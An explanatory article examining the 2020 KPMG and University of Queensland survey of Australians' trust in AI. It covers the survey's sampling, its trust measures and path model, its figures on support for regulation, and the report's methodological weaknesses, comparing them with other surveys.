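# KPMG and the University of Queensland's 2020 survey of Australians' trust in artificial intelligence

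## What was the 2020 survey, and how was it carried out?

In June and July 2020, three researchers at the University of Queensland asked 2,575 Australians how much they trusted artificial intelligence (AI) and who should control it. They worked with KPMG Australia, the local member of a global accounting and consulting firm. Roughly three in ten respondents were willing to trust AI, 96% thought it needed some regulation, and fewer than a third agreed that existing rules and laws made its use safe. Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) published the results that October as *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the first report in a series that had expanded to 47 countries by 2025.

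The researchers defined AI as computer systems that do tasks which usually require human intelligence, such as making predictions or decisions, to meet goals set by people but without explicit instructions from them. In mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, most people encountered such systems in navigation apps, product recommendations and voice assistants.

### Who did the work, and who paid

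Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management who studies trust in organisations, led the project, with Steve Lockey and Caitlin Curtis as research fellows. Their article for the academic news site The Conversation, *Australians have low trust in artificial intelligence*, describes the report as "produced with KPMG". The report's opening page lists five KPMG employees as advisers, including the firm's AI capability lead and its global leader for business and human rights. The researchers also thank four KPMG partners for input and feedback. It is unclear how far any of these people shaped the questionnaire. The advisers' formal role was smaller than in a companion report from the same year, *Achieving Trustworthy AI* (Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues, 2020), which lists three of the five as co-authors.

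Gillespie's post is the closest tie between the university and the firm. UQ Business School set up a Chair in Organisational Trust in partnership with KPMG Australia and appointed Gillespie as its first holder. As part of the partnership, Gillespie was to launch a research project on trust in the digital age, with AI as a leading example. The 2020 survey fits that description well. Gillespie later took up a chair at the University of Melbourne, again with KPMG Australia as industry partner, according to that university's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*.

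Lockey and colleagues name no funder for the 2020 survey. The best evidence comes from a later report in the series, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Global Study*, in which Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues acknowledge an Australian Government grant and a grant attached to the KPMG chair, and state that the university team led the design, analysis and reporting. It is a reasonable guess, but unconfirmed, that the chair's money also supported the 2020 survey. This matters somewhat because KPMG sells assurance services, and the researchers went on to recommend more assurance for AI.

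### Australia in 2020

A few months before the survey, the Australian Government published *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), which set out eight voluntary principles, including fairness, privacy protection, transparency and accountability. In *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, Karen Andrews, then Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, named five firms that had agreed to try them out (two banks, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI). She presented the exercise as a way to build Australians' trust in AI, which nobody had yet measured in any detail.

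The pandemic then tested Australians' trust in technology. On 26 April 2020 the government launched COVIDSafe, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record close contacts so health officials could trace infections. The Australian Academy of Science (2020) counted 5.7 million downloads by 15 May, the fastest uptake of any app in Australian history. Many people still did not install it. Biddle, Edwards and colleagues (2020) surveyed adults for the Australian National University (ANU) that May. *Data trust and data privacy in the COVID-19 period*, their paper on the survey, reports that about a fifth of those who had not tried to install the app said their main reason was that they did not trust the government with their data.

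Yet the same ANU survey showed that trust in institutions had risen. On a scale of 1 to 10, Australians rated their trust in the federal government to keep their data private at an average of 5.5 in October 2018 and 6.3 in May 2020. Ratings of banks, universities and even social media companies rose too. Biddle and colleagues advise caution because the questions before these ones differed between the two years, but the rises were large. The Queensland researchers therefore collected their answers, from 24 June to 21 July, when trust in institutions was above its pre-pandemic level, but infections in Melbourne were climbing again and critics were calling COVIDSafe a failure.

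Lockey and colleagues justified their survey by pointing to a lack of local evidence. They wrote that current thinking rested on "supposition, speculation and surveys in other jurisdictions", and called their survey the first "deep dive" into the Australian public's trust in AI, which is partly right.

Researchers at Monash University ran a national survey of attitudes to AI before KPMG and the University of Queensland did. Selwyn, Gallo Cordoba and colleagues (2020), in *AI for social good?*, put 73 questions to 2,019 adults from a commercial online panel between 1 and 24 April. The questions covered support for AI, its social risks, and confidence in organisations to develop and manage AI in the public interest. An internal Monash grant paid for the work. Monash University's *Aussies supportive, but sketchy, about role of AI in society* reports that 87.3% of respondents supported a new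 body to govern AI, and that they had the least confidence in Amazon and Facebook. Williams (2020) had covered the results for IT Brief, in an article with the same title, by 4 September, so Australian figures on confidence and regulation were available a month before the KPMG report came out.

A team from Griffith, Wollongong and Sydney universities had run its survey even earlier, in the second half of March, but didn't publish the findings until 2022, in *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*. The team focused on support for particular uses of AI and on what people valued in them. Neither team set out to measure trust itself, with separate questions on whether people would rely on AI and whether they thought it deserved reliance. The claim to be first is correct in that narrower sense.

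### How the researchers found their respondents

The 2,575 respondents came from a research panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Lockey and colleagues matched the sample to Australian Bureau of Statistics figures on gender, age and state. Women made up 51% of the sample, and 31% of respondents lived in New South Wales. Respondents' incomes matched the population's only broadly. About 13% had taken at least one university course in computer science.

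A sample can match the population on age, gender and state but still over-represent people who trust institutions more, or less, than average. COVIDSafe downloads offer another partial check on this. In the 2020 survey, 43% of respondents had downloaded the app, compared with 44% in the ANU survey, whose 3,249 respondents came from a randomly recruited panel.

Comparing the app's download rate in the two surveys helps test whether the Queensland panel was unusually trusting or distrustful, because downloading the app was closely associated with trust. Biddle and colleagues estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in trust that organisations would protect data was associated with a 15-point higher chance of having the app. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.) On that estimate, a panel half a standard deviation too trusting or too distrustful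 would have missed the ANU figure by between seven and eight points, a noticeable gap. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would move the rate by only 1.5 points, which is within the ordinary chance variation between two surveys of this size. The check therefore rules out a badly skewed panel but not a mildly skewed one.

The dates also differ. The ANU figure is from mid and late May, a month or more before the Queensland fieldwork began, and more people could have installed the app in that time. The University of Melbourne's *Australia's Privacy Attitudes* puts downloads at 44% by June, so the rate had probably levelled off. More fundamentally, trusting an organisation to look after data is different from trusting AI.

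### Five versions of the same questions

Lockey and colleagues wrote some of their questions in five versions and assigned each respondent to one at random, because people may feel differently about AI in general than about a system that helps their doctor. One version was about AI in general, and the other four were each about a specific AI system, which respondents read about before they answered. The research team wrote the descriptions with help from experts in each field and based them on systems already in use.

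| Described use | What the system does | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Compares a patient's data with existing databases and recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Doctors |
| Policing | Analyses crime data to predict likely crime locations and types of offender | Police deciding where to place officers |
| Human resources | Collects and compares data on employees to predict and evaluate their performance | Managers deciding on hiring and promotion |
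| Investment | Analyses data sources in real time and recommends shares to trade | Individual investors |

Random assignment is the strongest part of the design. Chance decided whether someone read about police or doctors, for example, so the groups should be similar in age, politics, temperament and everything else. If their answers differ by more than luck would explain, the description is the likely cause. In all four descriptions, though, a person makes the final decision, so the survey has little bearing on how Australians felt about systems that make decisions on their own.

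When answers about the four specific AI systems were similar, the researchers combined them into one category. When that category also resembled the answers about AI in general, they combined all of them. They describe their test for merging as the absence of "meaningful" or "substantive" differences and give no numerical threshold. Readers of the charts therefore need to check which answers each figure covers. For instance, the often-quoted 45% who would not share information with an AI system combines answers about AI in general with answers about the specific systems.

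### How they measured trust

The central measure was willingness to trust. Respondents answered eight questions about how willing they were to rely on information from an AI system or to share information with one. Each question had seven possible answers, from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing", with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. The researchers combined the three unwilling answers into one group and the three willing answers into another when reporting percentages, and left the middle answer as neutral.

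This makes the charts easy to read, but it hides how strongly people feel. A hundred people who all answered "somewhat unwilling" would appear as 100% unwilling, and so would a hundred who all answered "completely unwilling". Lockey and colleagues also give average scores, which recover some of the lost detail. On the scale of 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, respondents averaged 3.7 for relying on AI output and 3.5 for sharing information.

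Perceived trustworthiness is what a respondent believes about AI systems, while willingness to trust is about what the respondent would do. The researchers divided perceived trustworthiness into two parts. The first, ability, covers accuracy and reliability, and a sample item reads "I believe [AI applications] produce output that is accurate". The second, integrity and humanity, covers ethical design, openness about data and respect for people's rights, and its sample item asks whether AI applications rest on sound ethical principles such as fairness. The division is sensible, since a person can think a system is accurate and still not want to give it their medical records. For their path analysis, which estimates what is associated with trust, the researchers combined willingness and trustworthiness into a single factor.

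The survey measured acceptance with one question, which asked respondents to pick the statement that best matched their view: that they reject, tolerate, accept, approve or embrace AI. "Accept" was the middle option, and the published chart shows no option for people without an opinion, so some who chose it may have been indifferent.

### How precise the figures are

Any survey that questions a sample in place of the whole population will be off by some amount through luck alone. For a random sample the usual margin of error, the range that would capture the true figure in 95 samples out of 100, is

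1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is one half. With n = 2,575 it comes to 1.9 percentage points, so a reported 50% would mean something between 48% and 52%.

The margin of error is wider for the questions with five versions, because fewer people answered each one. If the groups were equal, each had 515 members and a margin of 4.3 points. Sampling error affects both groups in a comparison, so the gap between them has to exceed about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Support was 49% for AI in healthcare and 34% for AI in human resources, a gap of 15 points, but a gap of three or four points between specific systems could be due to chance. The groups may also have been unequal. If the researchers gave half the sample the questions on AI in general and split the rest four ways,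 each specific system would have had about 320 respondents and a margin of 5.5 points.

Readers have to do these calculations themselves because Lockey and colleagues don't report margins of error or group sizes. They also don't name the panel company or give the response rate, so readers can't tell how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

A bigger problem with the formula is that it assumes a random sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection. Panel members choose to join, so adults who never sign up or are not online have no chance of being chosen. Matching on age and state does not fix this, because a panel can contain the right number of women over 70 in Queensland and still include only those who like answering surveys online. This possible bias is a particular concern in a survey about technology, and a larger panel would not reduce it.

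A better method was available. *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* uses two samples, 2,448 people selected at random and 2,000 from a web panel. The researchers asked both samples some of the same questions, then weighted the panel members to resemble the random sample in education, health, early adoption of technology and several other respects. This weighting made the panel's margins of error about 27% wider than the simple formula gives. Lockey and colleagues do not describe adjusting their sample in this way.

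That study also offers an outside check on the 2020 survey. It found that 60% of Australians supported the development of AI, and Monash University reported 63%. In the Queensland sample, 57% supported the "development and use" of AI in general. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap, since it is easier to favour developing a technology than using it. The three results are within six points of each other, which suggests that the panel's figure for general support was roughly right. Neither of the other two surveys had a comparable question on willingness to trust AI, the result that made the 2020 survey known.

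## How far did Australians trust AI, and what explained their trust?

Of the respondents who answered about AI in general, 31% were willing to trust it, 39% were unwilling and 30% were neutral. People were slightly warier of the specific AI systems, with 27% willing, 46% unwilling and 27% neutral. Lockey and colleagues called this low trust and wrote that most Australians were "unwilling or ambivalent". For AI in general, 69% were unwilling or neutral, but 61% were willing or neutral. The average scores were just below the neutral point, which suggests that the public was lukewarm rather than hostile.

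Across all five versions of the questions, 45% of respondents were unwilling to share their information with an AI system, and 40% were unwilling to rely on its output.

| | AI in general | Specific AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust / neutral / unwilling | 31 / 30 / 39 | 27 / 27 / 46 |
| Agree that AI has ability / neutral / disagree | 56 / 29 / 15 | 44 / 35 / 21 |
| Agree that AI has integrity and humanity / neutral / disagree | 33 / 35 / 32 | 42 / 29 / 29 |
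| Support development and use / neutral / oppose | 57 / 26 / 17 | 41 / 31 / 28 |
| Benefits greater / about equal / risks greater | 43 / 31 / 26 | 32 / 32 / 36 |

*All figures are percentages.*

### Able, but not necessarily ethical

More people thought that AI in general was accurate and reliable (56%) than were willing to trust it (31%). *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), Gillespie and Lockey's later 47-country study from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, gives a sensible explanation for such gaps, which is that relying on a system or giving it data exposes a person to harm in a way that believing it works well does not.

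Doubts about ethics may also have held trust down, but the evidence is mixed. Only 33% agreed that AI in general was built with integrity and humanity, and a similar share, 31%, were willing to trust it. When asked about specific systems, more people (42%) agreed that they were built this way, but fewer (27%) were willing to trust them.

Belief in ability, by contrast, fell from 56% for AI in general to 44% for the specific systems. Lockey and colleagues suggest that people can judge a specific system on its merits but rely on stereotypes when they think about AI as a whole. That may be right, but 81% of respondents had not known that systems like the four in the survey existed, so most were judging them from a short description. In all four descriptions a person made the final decision, which may also have eased some of the ethical worries.

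### Why support was higher than trust

Of those surveyed, 57% supported the development and use of AI in general, but only 31% were willing to trust it. At least 26% therefore supported AI without being willing to trust it. These positions are compatible because a person can welcome a technology for society without wanting to depend on it. More people thought the benefits of AI in general outweighed the risks (43%) than thought the opposite (26%).

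Lockey and colleagues misreported opposition to AI in general. Their text gives 57% in support, 26% ambivalent and 28% opposed, which adds up to 111%. In their chart, 6% strongly opposed it and 11% somewhat opposed it, so the correct figure is 17%. The 28% is for the specific AI systems, which 11% strongly opposed and 17% somewhat opposed. The error makes Australians look more divided than they were, because supporters of AI in general outnumbered opponents by more than three to one, not two to one. It also obscures how many people distrusted AI without opposing it. That group was at least 22% of respondents, since 39% were unwilling to trust AI and 17% opposed it.

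Answers on acceptance were similarly mild: 7% of respondents rejected AI, 28% tolerated it, 42% accepted it, 16% approved of it and 7% embraced it.

Support for the four AI systems ranged from 49% for healthcare to 34% for human resources. In healthcare, 42% of people thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, while in human resources 42% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Lockey and colleagues do not give support figures for the other two systems, policing and investment.

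Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) found a similar pattern in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies. They concluded that people favour AI that adds to human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and are more sceptical when it seems to replace human judgement or threaten rights. Replacement cannot fully explain the Australian results, because a person made the final decision in both descriptions, a manager in one and a doctor in the other. A more likely reason is that the healthcare system helps the person whose data it uses, while the human resources system helps someone else judge that person.

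### AI at work

Answers about the workplace support that explanation. Among respondents, 79% were at least moderately comfortable with AI monitoring an organisation's security, and at least 65% felt the same about AI automating or assisting with tasks. They were much less comfortable when employees were the target. Between 46% and 57% reported low comfort with AI that monitors staff, evaluates their performance or helps to choose recruits.

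Only 18% of respondents agreed AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, and 59% disagreed. If AI took over their job, 93% would expect advance notice, 92% a chance to retrain and 89% a move to another role. At the time, though, 62% said AI was involved in a fifth of their work or less.

### Differences between groups

Younger people trusted AI more. Among those aged 18 to 39, 36% were willing to trust it, compared with 24% of those aged 40 to 55 and 23% of those 56 and over. Support for AI in the same three groups was 57%, 40% and 41%. These support figures must combine answers about AI in general with answers about the specific systems, because otherwise they could not average 57%.

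People with computing experience were also more likely to trust AI (38% against 25% of everyone else) and to support it (60% against 43%). Age may explain some of this difference, since the published comparison does not separate its effect from that of experience. Even in the most trusting groups, fewer than four in ten people were willing to trust AI. University graduates were more accepting of AI but not noticeably more trusting. Lockey and colleagues found no differences by gender, income or region.

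### How much people knew about AI

Only 51% of respondents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, while 40% had not and 9% didn't know. Most (61%) rated their understanding of AI as low, but 86% wanted to learn more.

People recognised AI most easily when it had a body or a voice, as in driverless cars and virtual assistants, but often missed it in ordinary software. Although 78% used social media, 59% did not know that social media apps use AI.

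Anyone who uses social media already gives information to AI systems. Since 78% of respondents used social media and 45% said they were unwilling to share information with an AI system, at least 23% were doing something they said they were unwilling to do. Many of them probably didn't realise it. The trust questions therefore measured how people felt about AI when asked about it by name, which is a poor guide to their behaviour.

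### How the path model works

Lockey and colleagues used path analysis to find out what explained trust. In this method, researchers decide which factors might influence which others and draw an arrow for each link. Software then estimates a coefficient for each arrow, which describes how strongly the two factors are associated when the other factors in the model are held constant. A negative coefficient means that as one factor rises, the other tends to fall.

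In the survey's path model, five factors predict trust in AI. The four main ones are familiarity with AI and the beliefs that current safeguards are sufficient, that AI's effects on society are uncertain, and that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. The fifth, whether a person answered about AI in general or about a specific system, is a very weak predictor. Trust in turn predicts acceptance of AI, with a coefficient of .44. The coefficient from safeguards to trust is .50, and multiplying the two gives the indirect link from safeguards to acceptance, .50 × .44 = .22.

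| Factor | Link to trust | Link to acceptance through trust |
|---|---|---|
| Current safeguards are sufficient | .50 | .22 |
| AI's effects are uncertain | −.20 | −.09 |
| AI will create more jobs than it eliminates | .17 | .07 |
| Familiarity with AI | .13 | .06 |

Lockey and colleagues don't define the "B" they use to label the coefficients, but they compare the coefficients directly, which would make little sense if each factor had its own units. The coefficients are therefore probably standardised, or expressed in standard deviations. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report also defines "B" that way.

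On that reading, the model predicts that a person who rates the sufficiency of the safeguards one standard deviation higher than someone else will be half a standard deviation higher in trust and 0.22 of a standard deviation higher in acceptance. One standard deviation is roughly the distance from the middle of the sample to the top sixth. If acceptance in the model is the five-option question, scored from 1 for "reject" to 5 for "embrace", the published percentages give it a standard deviation of almost exactly one point. The predicted difference in acceptance is then about a fifth of the distance between tolerating AI and accepting it, which is modest for what the researchers call the strongest driver.

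It is also unclear whether safeguards had the strongest link to acceptance. In the model, safeguards are linked to acceptance only through trust, so their total link is .22. The other three main factors are also linked to acceptance directly, but Lockey and colleagues do not publish those coefficients. If the direct link for uncertainty were about −.13, its total link to acceptance would be as strong as that of safeguards.

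### Does confidence in the law cause trust?

Curtis and colleagues told a general audience that the strongest driver of trust was the belief that current regulations and laws make AI safe. The report goes further and recommends stronger regulation as "a clear pathway to enhancing trust in AI". Both statements rely on the assumption that confidence in the law leads to trust.

The survey cannot show which factor came first, because each person answered all the questions at one point in time. The researchers chose the direction of the arrows in their model before the software estimated anything. If a model contains only two standardised measures, the coefficient between them equals their correlation, which is the same whichever way the arrow points. Adding more factors changes the coefficients but still does not establish the order.

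There is good reason to think that trust also influences whether people consider current law sufficient, because that judgment depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who already trusts AI will think it needs little control and can reasonably conclude that the existing rules are enough, while someone who fears it will find the same rules too weak. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a survey of 1,099 Americans, similarly treats trust in AI as a predictor of whether people want policies to slow or ban its development. Wanting such policies is different from thinking current law insufficient, but the paper shows that the Australian model could also have treated trust as the predictor.

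General faith in institutions could also produce both beliefs. People who have it may assume that the government has AI under control and that the companies building it are competent. Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions can stand in for confidence in AI itself. The Queensland researchers asked respondents how confident they were in governments, companies and universities to handle AI, but left those answers out of the model. Some of the .50 may therefore reflect confidence in institutions. *Conditional Values* (2026) argues, however, that trust in AI's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in regulators are not interchangeable, so a model needs to measure them separately.

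The wording of the questions adds to the problem, because two of the five statements about safeguards partly measure trust in AI. One was "The current law helps me feel that the use of AI is safe". A person who thinks AI is unsafe can hardly agree with that, whatever they know about the law. The other was about whether there were enough safeguards to make the respondent comfortable with AI. Answers to both would correlate with answers to the trust questions even if the law made no difference to anyone. The statement "I feel the current rules and regulations are sufficient to control AI" was better because it is mainly about the rules.

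Although 40% of respondents had not come across AI in the past year, only 5% to 8% gave no answer or said they didn't know when asked about each safeguard. Many can't have known much about the regulations, so they must have been expressing a general feeling about AI or the government.

Safeguards were the strongest explanation for trust only among the factors compared in the Australian model. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested 19 factors in a survey of 2,187 people in China and found that qualities of the AI itself mattered most, above all its warmth and competence. Warmth resembles what the Queensland researchers called integrity and humanity, and competence resembles what they called ability. The Australian model treated beliefs about these qualities as part of trust, so it could not compare them with safeguards as explanations for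 it.

Lockey and colleagues don't publish fit statistics, which measure how closely a model reproduces the relationships in the data, so readers can't tell whether the model describes the survey answers well. Even a good fit wouldn't show which factors influence which, because models that assume opposite directions of influence can fit equally well.

Only the fifth arrow, which runs from the version of the questions, was tested by experiment, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Its coefficient was .03, the smallest they published. The researchers could have tested safeguards the same way, by telling a random half of each group that a law covered the system they were reading about.

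### The best defence of the finding

The researchers' strongest evidence came from a later University of Melbourne and KPMG study, which fitted a similar model to answers from 46,524 people in 47 countries. Institutional factors again had the strongest link to trust (.62), even though the model now included the expected benefits of AI (.23). The link from trust to acceptance was .43, almost the same as in 2020. This time the researchers published fit statistics, which showed that the model fitted the data well. A 17-country study by the same team in 2023 had also produced a similar model, so the 2020 result was not unique to one Australian panel.

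The main objections still apply to the repeated analysis, because the later answers also came from one-off surveys. The institutional factor in the 2025 model also combines satisfaction with current safeguards and confidence in the organisations that use AI, so it is impossible to tell how much of the .62 concerns the law. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, which is unusually high for a model of people's attitudes. The researchers may have found nearly everything that matters, or several of the questions may have measured the same general feeling about AI.

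Some evidence supports the direction of the arrow, from confidence in safeguards to trust. Earlier research on online services, which the 2025 report cites, gives a plausible mechanism, which is that people take a risk with an unfamiliar technology more readily when they believe that rules will protect them. In the survey behind *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), Europeans rated new national laws among the most important measures for increasing trust in AI, along with openness from AI providers and public education. People are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, but these answers are at least about safeguards coming first and trust following. It is reasonable to believe that confidence in the law contributes to trust, though the effect is probably smaller than .50.

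A law can build trust only if people know about it and believe it works. In the 47-country study, 83% of respondents were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. People covered by the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know about AI regulation or to think it adequate. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers attribute this to having surveyed people before the Act's first practical obligations began in February 2025.

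## Who did Australians want to govern AI, and what rules did they expect?

Lockey and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in each institution to develop and use AI in the public's best interests and, separately, to regulate and govern AI. On both questions, people had the most confidence in universities and defence bodies and the least in commercial organisations such as banks and retailers.

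| Institution | Develop and use AI | Regulate and govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Australian universities and research institutions | 55 | 45 |
| Defence forces (for regulation: security and defence agencies) | 51 | 46 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations | 37 | 27 |
| Technology companies | 34 | 25 |
| Federal government | 28 | 32 |
| State government | 27 | 28 |
| Commercial organisations | 24 | 19 |
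| Independent government-funded bodies | not asked | 34 |
| Existing regulatory agencies | not asked | 29 |

*Percentage of respondents with high or complete confidence; some institutions omitted.*

Australians had less confidence in universities and companies to regulate AI than to develop it. The researchers describe this as the general pattern, but it does not hold for governments. Confidence in the federal government was four points higher for regulating AI than for developing it, a gap too large to attribute to chance if the whole sample answered both questions.

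The researchers also point out that most people had at least moderate confidence in the government to regulate AI. The figure for the federal government was 68%, but most people had that much confidence in every institution on the list, including technology companies (55%) and commercial organisations (52%). The differences are clearer in the share of people with little or no confidence, which was 45% for commercial organisations, 43% for technology companies, 30% for the federal government and 15% for universities.

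### Why the most trusted bodies were not regulators

Universities have no legal power over the companies that sell AI, and the armed forces are not responsible for regulating civilian software. Both also develop AI, so as regulators they would be supervising their own work. Only 29% of respondents had high confidence in existing regulatory agencies, which do have legal power over these companies.

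The most likely explanation is that people rated the institutions in general and gave little thought to governing AI. Someone who respects the armed forces can express confidence in them without knowing how they would deal with a biased hiring system. Universities may also have rated slightly higher because a university helped run the survey. University ethics rules generally require researchers to tell participants who is running a study, so many respondents probably knew this.

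Lockey and colleagues suggest that business and government form partnerships with universities, research bodies and defence organisations. This advice suits the researchers' own employer, and the survey did not test it. For example, the researchers did not ask respondents whether they would find a bank's AI system more trustworthy if a university had helped to build it.

Just over 40% of people aged 18 to 39 had high confidence in technology companies to develop and use AI, compared with just under 30% of older people.

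### What people thought companies wanted

Beliefs about motive may partly explain the low confidence in business. Of those surveyed, 76% agreed that commercial organisations innovate with AI for financial gain (to cut labour costs and raise revenue), and 35% agreed that they do so to benefit society. The figures were 67% and 44% for government, and 57% and 44% for non-profits.

In the survey, 76% of respondents agreed that companies innovate for financial gain, and 35% agreed that they do so for societal benefit. According to the report's summary, most people believe companies innovate for financial gain "rather than for societal benefit", but the survey didn't ask people to choose between the two. Since the two figures add up to 111%, at least 11% of respondents agreed with both statements, and no more than 65% agreed only with the first.

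Perceived motives can't fully explain people's confidence in regulators either. More people saw a financial motive in government than in non-profits, yet 32% had high confidence in the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 24% for non-government scientific organisations. The comparison is loose, because many non-profits are not scientific organisations.

### Where the 96% comes from

The report's most striking claim about regulation is that 96% of Australians expected it. Respondents never answered a yes-or-no question on the subject. They saw an unfinished sentence, "AI should be regulated by", and ticked every ending they agreed with:

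- the government (66%)
- co-regulation, shared between government and industry (60%)
- existing regulators (59%)
- industry (42%)
- regulation is not needed (4%)

The 96% is everyone except the 4% who ticked that regulation is not needed. It includes people who ticked only "industry", which Lockey and colleagues describe as self-regulation. Someone who wants no new laws and is happy for companies to write their own rules could well have chosen that answer. The researchers don't say how many people ticked only "industry", but the share can't exceed 30%, because 66% ticked the government and 4% ticked that regulation is not needed. It was probably much lower, since people who wanted regulation ticked an average of 2.4 options each.

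The format also encouraged people to answer in favour of regulation. The sentence presupposes regulation, four of the five endings name a regulator, and the chart has no "don't know" category. People without a view had to tick something or skip the question, and those who skipped it also count towards the 96% unless the researchers removed them.

A safer reading is that at least two-thirds of Australians wanted the government to regulate AI, but many of them doubted it would do the job well. If 66% wanted government regulation and 32% had high confidence in the federal government as a regulator, at least 34% wanted government regulation without having that confidence. This is reasonable because only governments can pass laws. Respondents also couldn't choose universities or defence agencies, the institutions they trusted most, because neither was on the list.

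### Did support for regulation fall?

Later surveys in the series produced much lower figures. The University of Queensland's *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (2023) reports that 70% of Australians expected AI to be regulated. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Australian summary of the 47-country study, reports that 77% thought regulation was necessary. Compared with the 96%, these figures look like a sharp fall in support followed by a partial recovery.

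The change in the question is a better explanation. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked people how far they agreed that "Regulation of AI is needed", and counted only those who agreed. Their full report on the 47 countries, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 70% agreed, 17% thought regulation unnecessary and 13% were unsure. Counting everyone who did not reject regulation, as in 2020, would have raised the global figure by 13 points to 83%, before any effect from the tick-box format.

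The 70% and the 77% are easier to compare with each other. The University of Queensland's announcement doesn't include the wording of the question that produced the 70%, but if the question was the same in both studies, the rise is probably real. Each study surveyed about 1,000 people per country, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points.

Support in 2020 was probably above 70%, since 87.3% of people in Monash University's survey that April favoured a new body to govern AI. But the 96% figure is too high to use as a baseline for measuring change.

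Respondents' choice of regulator also depended on the options they were given, and the 2020 question offered neither international law nor a new regulator just for AI. After the 2023 study, KPMG's James Mabbott, who advised on the 2020 survey, told iTnews that the public expected an independent AI regulator (*Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*). *Australia's distrust in AI spurs calls for greater governance* (O'Neill, 2025) reports that in the 2025 study, 78% of Australians supported international laws, 80% supported oversight by government and existing regulators, and 77% supported co-regulation. People tend to approve of most official-sounding regulators a survey offers, so small gaps between the options mean little, but the 17-point gap in 2020 between existing regulators and industry is harder to dismiss.

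### What the rules should deal with

Lockey and colleagues listed twelve problems that AI might cause or worsen and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage each one carefully. For each problem, between 90% and 97% of respondents said this was very or extremely important. The report's summary describes this as the view of "All Australians", which is a slight exaggeration.

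Answers varied much more when respondents rated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of Australians within ten years. About 70% thought this likely for fake online content, surveillance and breaches of data privacy, and 67% for cyber attacks. The figure was 56% for misdiagnosis of disease and for bias in human resources, and 51% for unemployment caused by technology. Only 35% thought it likely for autonomous weapons, while 50% thought it unlikely. These answers are a better guide to what worried people, because respondents had a reason to rate some problems lower than others.

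The researchers also asked how important each of 40 practices was for trusting AI systems. They grouped the practices under eight principles, which they adapted mainly from the European Commission's 2019 guidelines and Australia's own AI ethics principles.

| Principle | What it asks for | High importance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Developers check accuracy before and during use | 91 |
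| Data privacy, security and governance | Organisations protect data and use it only for the agreed purpose | 90 |
| Human agency and oversight | People with the right expertise supervise the system | 89 |
| Transparency and explainability | Organisations explain how the system works and uses data | 85–86 |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Organisations check results regularly for unfair bias | 85–86 |
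| Accountability and contestability | Someone answers for mistakes, and people can ask for a human review | 85–86 |
| AI literacy | People get help to understand AI | 84 |
| Risk and impact mitigation | Organisations assess and reduce possible harm | 83 |

Lockey and colleagues call these results a "clear public endorsement" and a "blueprint" for AI that people can trust. Calling them an endorsement is fair enough, since hardly anyone objected to any of the principles. But they are much less useful as a blueprint, because the survey let people rate everything as highly important, and most did. An organisation building a system needs to know what to do when principles conflict. For example, checking a system for racial bias may require data on people's race that a strict privacy rule would stop the organisation from collecting.

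### What opinions of current safeguards rested on

Respondents also judged five statements about existing rules. Between 43% and 47% disagreed that the safeguards were sufficient, 25% to 32% agreed, and about a fifth were neutral. Respondents were most doubtful that current rules and regulations could control AI, with 47% disagreeing and 25% agreeing. On whether the government regulated AI adequately, 45% disagreed and 28% agreed.

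Confidence in safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in the path model, but the 2020 survey didn't test what people knew about the safeguards. The 2025 study did, and only 10% of its Australian respondents were aware of any regulations or policies on AI in their country. Across four similar statements, an average of 30% agreed that safeguards were adequate, 56% disagreed and 14% were neutral. So 86% gave an opinion, and at least 76% did so without being aware of any AI law or policy in Australia.

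In 2020 Australia had no law written specifically for AI, so people who had never heard of one could reasonably have guessed that there wasn't much regulation, and they could have been right. Australia did have voluntary principles, and its general laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination covered some uses of AI. The answers are therefore good evidence that people did not feel protected, but little evidence of whether the general laws were failing or which ones needed to change.

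Results from other countries suggest that awareness of AI rules may affect whether people think the safeguards are sufficient. In the 2025 study, clear majorities thought they were sufficient in India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. All six were among the seven countries Gillespie and colleagues list as having the highest awareness. But people in those countries were also more positive about AI in general, so learning about the rules may not be what reassured them.

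### Would checks and certificates make people use AI?

Respondents then said whether each of five assurance mechanisms, which are checks meant to show that an AI system meets ethical standards, would make them more willing to use an AI system. Eighty per cent said regular reviews by an independent body would. The figure was 78% for both a code of conduct at the organisation using the system and a review by an AI ethics board, 76% for national standards for explainability and transparency, and 71% for an ethics certificate.

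Lockey and colleagues conclude that organisations can "directly build trust" by adopting such mechanisms, but the survey question can't support that conclusion. "More willing" has no baseline, so a person who moved from completely unwilling to merely unwilling would count as a yes and still not use the system. The question also describes a hypothetical situation in which the check is free and respondents have just read about it. In practice, a certificate may cost money, slow a product down or go unnoticed.

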